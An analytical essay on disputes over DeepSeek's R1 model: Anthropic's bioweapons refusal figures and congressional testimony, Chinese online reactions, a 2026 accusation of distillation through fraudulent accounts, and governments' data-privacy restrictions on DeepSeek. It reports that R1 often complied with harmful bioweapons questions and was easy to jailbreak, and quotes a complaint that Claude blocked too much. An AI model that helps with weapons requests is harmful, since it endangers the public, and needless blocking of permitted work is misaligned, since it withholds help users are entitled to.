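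The first figures seem to have come on 25 June, when Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark testified to a committee of the US House of Representatives. Clark (2025) stated in *Testimony of Jack Clark* that R1 rarely refused questions about biological weapons, even when malicious intent was clear. The only version of R1 for which he gave a count was R1-0528, an update from May, which refused 4 of 24 expert-level questions that experts had rated as concerning. Two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12. If all three models were equally likely to refuse, a gap this large in Claude's favour would appear only once or twice in a hundred tries, so the difference is probably real.

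The difference is still one of degree, since the Claude models failed to refuse about half the questions. Representative Haley Stevens later told Clark that models like Claude "consistently refuse those same requests". In his written reply, Clark repeated the figures but did not correct her.

Clark also reported how well the models did on a set of tests about designing and acquiring pandemic pathogens. R1 scored about 17 out of 100, R1-0528 about 22, Claude Sonnet 3.7 about 50, and Claude Sonnet 4 more than 80. So R1 would help with such tasks but was mostly not very good at them, although it did better than the newest Claude models on the hardest questions in one bioweapons test.

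Anthropic's written answers of 10 September are consistent with Amodei's caveat that current models were not yet dangerous. In *Questions for the Record*, Clark (2025) wrote that the R1 models lacked capabilities that would create "materially new national security risks", though they often complied with harmful requests. He also wrote that DeepSeek had not publicly committed to the basics of responsible development. He overlooked the AI Safety Commitments that DeepSeek signed in December 2024, but he was right that the company had published no testing policy of its own.

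### The replies on WeChat and Weibo

During the interview, Schneider joked that Amodei's remarks about authoritarian government would keep it from going viral in China. But some WeChat accounts published full translations, including those remarks, according to ChinaTalk's *China on Dario, DeepSeeking Truth, Ali + DeepSeek*. One was removed, though ChinaTalk does not say by whom. Others stayed up, as did a version on the video site Bilibili.

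ChinaTalk quoted five Chinese accounts:

- 宝玉xp, on Weibo, thought Amodei was still playing down DeepSeek's achievements, but noticed that he now counted it as a new competitor. It added that many users of X thought he was advertising DeepSeek by accident, and that many people were already annoyed by how much Claude blocked.
- AI趋势全天候 (roughly "AI trends around the clock"), on WeChat, agreed that AI safety matters, but warned about people who use it "as a shield to enforce technological hegemony".
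- 风投十年 ("ten years of venture capital"), also on WeChat, found the double standards astonishing, since Amodei called DeepSeek's model unsafe and then invited Chinese researchers to the United States.
- 智东西, a WeChat account, called his views "rather extreme" and thought he had exposed the logic behind some US measures against China.
- 子川投资笔记 ("Zichuan's investment notes"), another WeChat account, concluded that he thought containing China mattered more than AI safety, and that he was shifting responsibility for AI's risks onto China.

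ChinaTalk conducted the interview and also chose and translated the five posts. It linked to the originals and archived copies, so readers of Chinese can check the translations, but five posts can't show what most people thought. In the translated passages, the disagreement is about Amodei's purposes, and nobody disputes the bioweapons result or asks to see the data.

#### Was safety a cover for dominance?

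This charge is only partly fair as a description of the interview. Amodei had made his case for export controls a week earlier without using the bioweapons test, and he said openly that he wanted the US to stay ahead. He did connect that lead with safety in another way, saying that if the US were two years ahead, it could perhaps spend six months of that time making its own models safe. A critic can reasonably reply that this plan doesn't oblige American companies to spend the time that way.

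The charge fits Anthropic's later answers to Congress better. Stevens asked how urgent the threat from models without safeguards was, and what Congress should do about safety evaluations of foreign systems. Clark's first recommendation was to keep DeepSeek from getting the infrastructure it needed to overtake US developers. That might limit future models, but it would not add safeguards to R1, which anyone could already download.

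#### Was it a double standard to recruit Chinese researchers?

风投十年 summarised Amodei as saying that talented AI researchers in China have no future in cutting-edge AI, but the transcript contains no such statement. He said that Anthropic had no quarrel with researchers anywhere and that his concern was authoritarian government. Objecting to a government is consistent with hiring people who live under it. He also said he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods, which suggests that he did not only want to harm the company.

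The suspicion that Amodei wanted to draw talent away from China is correct. He said so, and he ranked that goal above his hope that DeepSeek would improve its safeguards.

#### Did he shift the blame onto China?

The critics were more justified in saying that Amodei made American caution depend on what China does. Some Americans argue against AI safety laws on the grounds that China would jump ahead if the US slowed down, and Amodei called that argument "absolutely correct". But 子川投资笔记 overstated his position by reporting that he saw acceleration as the only option. He thought some acceleration was necessary but warned that it left less time for care, and he supported export controls partly because they reduce the need to accelerate.

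The same account complained that Amodei wanted dialogue only on Western terms. This was exaggerated but had some basis. He was sceptical of cooperation with China but thought the US should try it, and he hoped the US would lead in setting up any international regime and negotiate "from a place of strength".

### What Anthropic's motives can show

Anthropic sells a competing model and campaigns for export controls, so there is good reason to ask for the questions, answers and scoring before relying on its test. These interests are not evidence that the result was false, because a company can profit from a true claim. Clark argued that such tests should stay private so that developers can't prepare their models for them. That is reasonable, especially for questions about weapons, but it means outsiders have to look for other evidence to support the result.

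Cisco and DeepSeek both found R1 very easy to jailbreak. But R1 clearly had some blocks when asked directly, since China Unicom's researchers found that it refused about two thirds of their risky Chinese prompts. Those prompts were not expert questions about bioweapons, so Amodei's phrase "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" may still have been accurate for Anthropic's test. Clark's later wording, that R1 rarely refused, is easier to defend. His testimony is also somewhat more credible because it includes details that don't help Anthropic's case, such as R1's good result on the hardest questions.

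### The 2026 dispute over copying

A year later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, made the more direct accusation that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's outputs and improve their own models. DeepSeek accounted for just over 150,000 of the three companies' more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, or about 1%, and MiniMax for more than 13 million.

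According to Anthropic, DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, grade responses, and produce "censorship-safe" alternatives to politically sensitive questions. Anthropic traced the accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers through metadata, which it described but did not publish. Anthropic's post does not date DeepSeek's activity or mention R1, so it is not evidence about how DeepSeek made R1.

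Anthropic also used the accusation to combine two complaints that Amodei had largely kept separate in early 2025. It argued that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original models' safeguards, and that copying undermines export controls. The claim about safeguards is plausible, but Anthropic reported no test of it in the post. Amodei had earlier credited V3 to DeepSeek's engineering, but Anthropic now attributed the three companies' advances "in significant part" to capabilities taken from American models.

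In the first official response, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning replied, "I'm not familiar with that", when asked about the accusation the next day (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on February 24, 2026*, 2026). Little evidence of the popular reaction has turned up. The headline of Deep News' *Anthropic Accuses Three Chinese AI Firms of "Illegal Distillation"* included Elon Musk's taunt that Anthropic was itself a thief. ShiZhen AI's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese AI Labs of Large-Scale Distillation Attack* drew attention to Anthropic's own settlements over pirated data.

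A fuller reply appeared on WeChat and then, in May, in English. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) makes several arguments, which vary in strength:

- Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over pirated books. This is a fair criticism of Anthropic, but has no bearing on whether DeepSeek used fraudulent accounts.
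- The US company behind the coding tool Cursor had built a model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 without saying so at first. The comparison is weak, because Moonshot had published Kimi's weights for others to build on, while Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China.
- Distillation can't replace innovation, such as DeepSeek's more efficient model designs. This is the best of the three, and it bears on what Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* called the core question, how much performance Chinese companies gain from copying. DeepSeek's small share of the exchanges makes the question especially relevant to it.

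The article never denies that the exchanges took place.

China's Ministry of Commerce answered at length in July, after US officials threatened sanctions over distillation. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), it said the accusations lacked "any actual evidence" and amounted to a double standard, since many US companies had distilled Chinese models. In September, three US agencies named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* reports that the advisory also disputed DeepSeek's training cost figure, which Amodei had been willing to accept. The ministry replied that distillation was a common and neutral technique and threatened countermeasures, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

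Anthropic had itself called distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method", but it objected to competitors using fraudulent accounts to copy Claude. The Commerce Ministry did not mention the accounts in either of its statements.

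## Bans abroad and the charge of suppression

The measures that governments took against DeepSeek in early 2025, which news reports often called bans, differed a great deal. Italy ordered the company to stop processing the data of anyone in the country. South Korea's privacy regulator got it to pause new downloads. Most other governments only told their own staff to keep DeepSeek off official devices, and private citizens could still use it. Governments mostly cited concerns about where users' data went and who could demand it, rather than jailbreaks.

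### What governments restricted, and why

The US Navy was among the first to restrict the use of DeepSeek's models. On 24 January it told its personnel not to use them, citing concerns about "the model's origin and usage", according to *DeepSeek One Year Later*, a survey of the regulatory response.

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, wrote to DeepSeek on 28 January to ask what personal data it collected and whether it stored the data in China. The company replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market, had removed its app from Italian app stores, and was not subject to the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. The Garante found that people in Italy could still use the website, and on 30 January it ordered DeepSeek to stop processing their data immediately. The Garante found in its order, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), that DeepSeek had not answered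 its main questions, had published its privacy policy only in English, had not explained its legal basis for each use of data, had no representative in the EU, and stored data in China without the safeguards the GDPR requires. The order does not address which requests the model would refuse.

The other early restrictions mostly covered official devices:

- Taiwan's digital ministry told government agencies on 31 January not to use DeepSeek, and the premier confirmed the ban on 3 February, as Taipei Times (2025) reported. It also covers public schools, state-owned enterprises and critical infrastructure. The ministry's notice, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs' *DeepSeek Prohibited in Government Agencies to Prevent Cybersecurity Risk*, gives the reasons as cross-border data transmission and possible leaks. The premier also mentioned copyright, censorship and biased training data.
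- Australia's Home Affairs department ordered federal bodies on 4 February to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems. InnovationAus' *DeepSeek banned from Australian government devices* quotes the official reason, which was DeepSeek's "extensive collection of data" and the risk that a foreign government could demand it in ways that conflict with Australian law.
- South Korean ministries, including those for defence, foreign affairs and trade, had blocked access by 6 February. Ministry sources said they were worried about how DeepSeek collected user data, according to Lim (2025), in *South Korea’s government is the latest to block China’s DeepSeek*.
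- Texas banned DeepSeek from state devices around the end of January, citing data collection and Chinese Communist Party infiltration of critical infrastructure, according to OECD's *Texas and Taiwan ban Chinese AI chatbot DeepSeek over security concerns* (2025). Virginia followed on 11 February. Its governor cited research that the app contained code able to send login details to China Mobile, a state-owned company.
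- Bureaus of the US Commerce Department told staff in February or March not to use DeepSeek on government equipment. One mass email, quoted by Freifeld (2025), in *US Commerce department bureaus ban China's DeepSeek on government devices, sources say*, gave the purpose as keeping the department's information systems safe.

DeepSeek admitted to South Korea's privacy regulator that it had paid too little attention to Korean privacy law and agreed to withdraw its app from local app stores on 15 February while it made changes, according to Fortune (2025). Existing users could keep using the app, though the regulator advised them not to enter personal information, as The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek App New Downloads Suspended* reports. The Korea Daily's *Korea suspends DeepSeek app downloads over user data transfer to ByteDance* quotes the regulator's 17 February statement that DeepSeek had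 been passing user data to ByteDance, TikTok's parent company.

The regulator published fuller findings on 24 April. DeepSeek had sent data, including the full text of users' prompts, to several companies in China and the United States without users' consent. DeepSeek said the transfers were for security and for improving the interface. The regulator thought sending the prompts was unnecessary, and DeepSeek had stopped new transfers on 10 April. During the inspection, DeepSeek also added an age check and a way for users to keep their prompts out of training. It accepted the regulator's recommendations, and downloads resumed on 28 April.

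### The Foreign Ministry's replies

The Chinese government gave its main reply on 6 February, when South Korea's Yonhap News Agency asked about restrictions in six countries. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the government valued data privacy and had "never asked and will never ask" anyone to collect or store data illegally. He added that China opposed overstretching the concept of national security and politicising trade and technology, and would protect its companies' lawful rights (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on February 6, 2025*, 2025).

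The promise never to ask for illegal data storage does not rule out lawful demands for data, and foreign officials were mainly worried about what Chinese law allows. The Czech cyber security agency, for example, later cited China's National Intelligence Law. In an order, the Florida Department of Financial Services quoted a provision about reading or collecting people's files and warned that DeepSeek's users may be exposing their searches to the Chinese government.

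The ministry's reply on 10 February was to a *China Daily* question about R1's performance and low cost, though it is easy to mistake for another answer to the bans. Guo referred technical questions to the "competent authorities", then praised open-source AI and repeated the line about national security. The ministry's official English text, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on February 10, 2025* (2025), says China takes "the safety and security of AI seriously". Global Times' *China opposes drawing ideological lines, says FM* (2025) reports the same remark as about "AI safety" alone. The ambiguity of *anquan* arises again here, and Guo gave no details that would settle which meaning he intended.

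By March the Foreign Ministry's answers had become shorter. AFP asked on 10 March about a report that President Trump was considering banning DeepSeek from government devices, and Reuters asked on 18 March about the Commerce Department. Spokesperson Mao Ning gave both almost the same two sentences, on overstretching national security and on protecting Chinese companies, and left out the earlier assurance about data (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on March 10, 2025*, 2025; *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on March 18, 2025*, 2025). Lou Qinjian, spokesperson for China's legislature, had repeated that assurance on 4 March when a reporter asked about DeepSeek, according to CGTN's *NPC spokesperson explains how China ensures data privacy, security* (2025).

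The ministry's position is hardest to defend in the case of South Korea. Nover reports in *South Korea halts downloads of DeepSeek* that, after the pause on downloads, the ministry urged South Korea not to politicise trade and said Chinese companies follow local laws. But DeepSeek had just admitted paying too little attention to those laws. When the regulator published its findings in April, Guo said he was "not aware of the specific situation", according to Global Times, while DeepSeek was fixing the problems. The company evidently treated the complaint as a legal matter it could resolve.

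### Were the bans an attempt to suppress Chinese technology?

Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the United Nations, presented the bans as part of a longer series. He named Huawei, TikTok and DeepSeek, then asked, in China Daily's version of the quote, "how many more do you want to ban?" He argued that DeepSeek's success showed that technological restrictions do not work.

Global Times' *Australia's ban on DeepSeek reflects ideological bias* (2025), published on 5 February, quotes Fu and three Chinese experts. Zhang Linghan, a legal scholar on the UN's AI advisory body, called the accusations against DeepSeek entirely unfounded and blamed them on Western anxiety about China's growing influence. Qin An, a cyber security specialist at the China Society of Police Law, thought the best response was to let the world experience how good DeepSeek was. Liu Wei, a laboratory director at Beijing University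 of Posts and Telecommunications, thought Australia was following the United States out of ideological discrimination. The newspaper is state-backed and quoted no expert who disagreed, so the article reflects the official case rather than the range of expert opinion in China.

Some of the accusations against DeepSeek had a basis, so calling them "entirely unfounded" is too strong. DeepSeek's own privacy policy stated that it stored data in China, and the Korean regulator later found that prompts had gone to other companies without consent. Other accusations had weaker support. Oregon's government, which blocked DeepSeek on 12 February, was alarmed that the app collected users' "keystroke patterns and rhythms", a phrase from DeepSeek's policy. DeepSeek later told the Korean regulator that it had never collected such data and had written the phrase before deciding what to collect. Outsiders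 mostly have to take the company's word for this, but Oregon had reason to believe what the policy said.

The pattern Fu describes is partly real. Australia's government restricted TikTok on official devices in 2023 and DeepSeek in 2025. But the Australian Department of Home Affairs' official list of such orders, *Protective Security Directions under the PSPF*, also includes a ban on products from the Russian security company Kaspersky, issued 17 days after the DeepSeek ban. That looks more like distrust of particular governments than a campaign against Chinese technology.

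Italy fits the pattern even less well. The Garante blocked ChatGPT in March 2023 on similar grounds, including poor information for users and no valid legal basis for training on personal data, and fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024. OpenAI made changes and got its service back within weeks of the block, whereas DeepSeek first told the Garante that European law did not apply to it.

The critics were right that DeepSeek's nationality mattered. The Navy cited the model's origin, and Taiwan's notice attributed the concern to DeepSeek being a Chinese product. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, denied that the app's country of origin was the reason for the ban, which is hard to reconcile with an order about a foreign government's demands for data. But a company's home country is relevant to this risk because it largely determines which government can compel the company to hand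 over data. Nationality is a much worse reason to doubt R1's mathematics or to assume that the model must be easy to jailbreak. Fu's objection to bans is also weaker because China itself blocks many foreign internet services, including Google and Facebook.

Searches of Zhihu, WeChat and Weibo found no dated posts about the restrictions, so ordinary Chinese users' views of them are unknown. Some users probably sympathized with the privacy complaint, because Weibo entries about DeepSeek already mentioned privacy and data leaks in January.

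### Should Australia have blocked American hosts too?

Liu's main argument was that if Australia were really worried about technological risks, it would also have had to block OpenAI and any other technology company that had "integrated with DeepSeek". OpenAI is an odd example because it is a competitor with its own models. Microsoft is a better example because it posted a notice that R1 was available on Azure, its cloud service. Julia Stoyanovich links to the notice in testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives.

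Whether the argument works depends on which risk Australia had in mind. Its stated reason was that a foreign government could demand the data DeepSeek collects. When Microsoft runs R1 on its own servers, users' prompts go to Microsoft and need not reach DeepSeek or any server in China, so Australia had no need to treat Microsoft the same way. A day after Liu's remarks appeared, *China slams politicization of tech as nations restrict DeepSeek* (2025), from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, explained that a downloaded model needs no internet connection and cannot send private data to third parties. That is a good defence of R1, but it also gives Australia a reason to ban the app while allowing other companies to host the model.

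Liu would have had a much stronger case if Australia had banned DeepSeek over jailbreaks. Anyone who hosts R1 gets a model with weak refusals, without the filters that stopped most jailbreaks in DeepSeek's own test. An American host that added no filters could therefore be safer for a user's privacy but worse at refusing to help with a crime. Political slant that comes from training also remains when another company hosts the model, which matters for Taiwan's complaint about censorship.

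Some governments distinguished between DeepSeek's service and its model. The Australian state of Victoria tells its public bodies to remove DeepSeek's products, but its *Administrative Guideline* exempts open-source models that run locally on a government system, if the entire codebase is open to inspection and suitable protections are in place. It is unclear whether R1 qualifies, because its published weights are billions of numbers that nobody can inspect as they would ordinary code. Taiwan let public universities and research institutions use DeepSeek with approval, and its science minister advised them to download the model to computers without personal data.

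Others also distrusted the weights. CyberCX, an Australian security company, thought it "almost certain" that DeepSeek's models, as well as its apps and data, were under the Chinese government's direction and control. In August 2025 the University of Idaho, following US Department of Energy requirements, banned downloadable DeepSeek models from devices owned by the department. People who believe the model itself could be compromised need to worry about American hosts too, so Liu's demand for consistency is fair in their case.

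#### India's approach

India came closest to treating Chinese and American services alike. In a memo dated 29 January, its finance ministry advised staff to avoid AI tools "such as ChatGPT, DeepSeek etc." on office devices because they put the confidentiality of government documents at risk. India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, nevertheless said India could host DeepSeek's open model on its own servers after security checks, so that Indian users and developers could benefit from it.

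The two positions are compatible. An official who pastes a confidential document into ChatGPT is also sending it to a foreign company, and hosting a model in India addresses that problem whether the model is American or Chinese. Hosting R1 there would not make it refuse more requests unless the Indian host added safeguards, and Vaishnaw's plan, as reported, concerned security checks and access.

News organisations still grouped India with the Western-led bans on DeepSeek. Yonhap's question to the Foreign Ministry listed it among the countries "banning or restricting" the service, and Rediff's *China vows to protect its firms after India, others ban DeepSeek* (2025) called the advice a ban in its headline. Neither mentioned that the memo also named ChatGPT. Two lawyers did ask the Delhi High Court for a complete ban on 19 February. In October the court asked how the government planned to deal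 with the security and privacy risks.

### The restrictions in 2026

Most of the official bans outlasted the excitement about R1. Italy's order was still in force a year later. Australia's was still on the official list in 2026, which also included an order from that February. The Czech government banned DeepSeek's services from public administration in July 2025, and the Netherlands barred civil servants from the app under a policy on countries with offensive cyber programmes, according to Insurance Journal's *Governments, Regulators Increase Scrutiny of Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek* (2026). South Korea, where DeepSeek cooperated, let downloads resume but planned follow-up inspections at least twice a year.

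Italy's competition authority investigated whether DeepSeek adequately warned users that its model may produce false information. This case was more closely related to the model's behaviour, but it concerned inaccurate answers rather than dangerous ones. The authority closed it after the company made binding commitments.

In June 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner asked Apple and Google to consider removing the app in Germany as illegal content, on the grounds that DeepSeek unlawfully transferred data to China. Neither company removed it. *DeepSeek One Year Later* disputes the legal reasoning because, under EU guidelines, the GDPR's special rules on transfers do not apply when a foreign company collects data directly from its users. DeepSeek would still have to meet the law's other requirements, such as security and a lawful basis, which the Garante had relied on.

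In the United States, the restrictions began as separate decisions by agencies and states. Two members of Congress introduced a bill in February 2025 to remove DeepSeek from federal agencies' devices, but it had not passed about a year later. Kansas approved a law covering state devices and networks in April 2025. That month, the *New York Times* reported that the Trump administration was considering penalties that would stop DeepSeek from buying US technology. The charge of suppression would fit such penalties better than it fits the device bans, because cutting off a company's supplies does nothing to protect the data its users have already sent. However, the US government had not designated DeepSeek a supply chain risk by March 2026, and Axios' *The U.S. government is treating DeepSeek better than Anthropic* (2026) contrasted this with the government's treatment of Anthropic, an American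 company.

DeepSeek continued to spread despite the restrictions. Its downloads rose 960% worldwide in the nine months after R1's release, and Microsoft's researchers estimated its market share at 89% in China, 43% in Russia and 11–18% in parts of Africa. Its share stayed low in Western countries, which *DeepSeek One Year Later* attributes to regulation, though the popularity of American chatbots there may also explain part of it. App figures exclude people who use the model through another company. Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek* reports that DeepSeek's models have regularly ranked among the most used on international platforms for open-source models.
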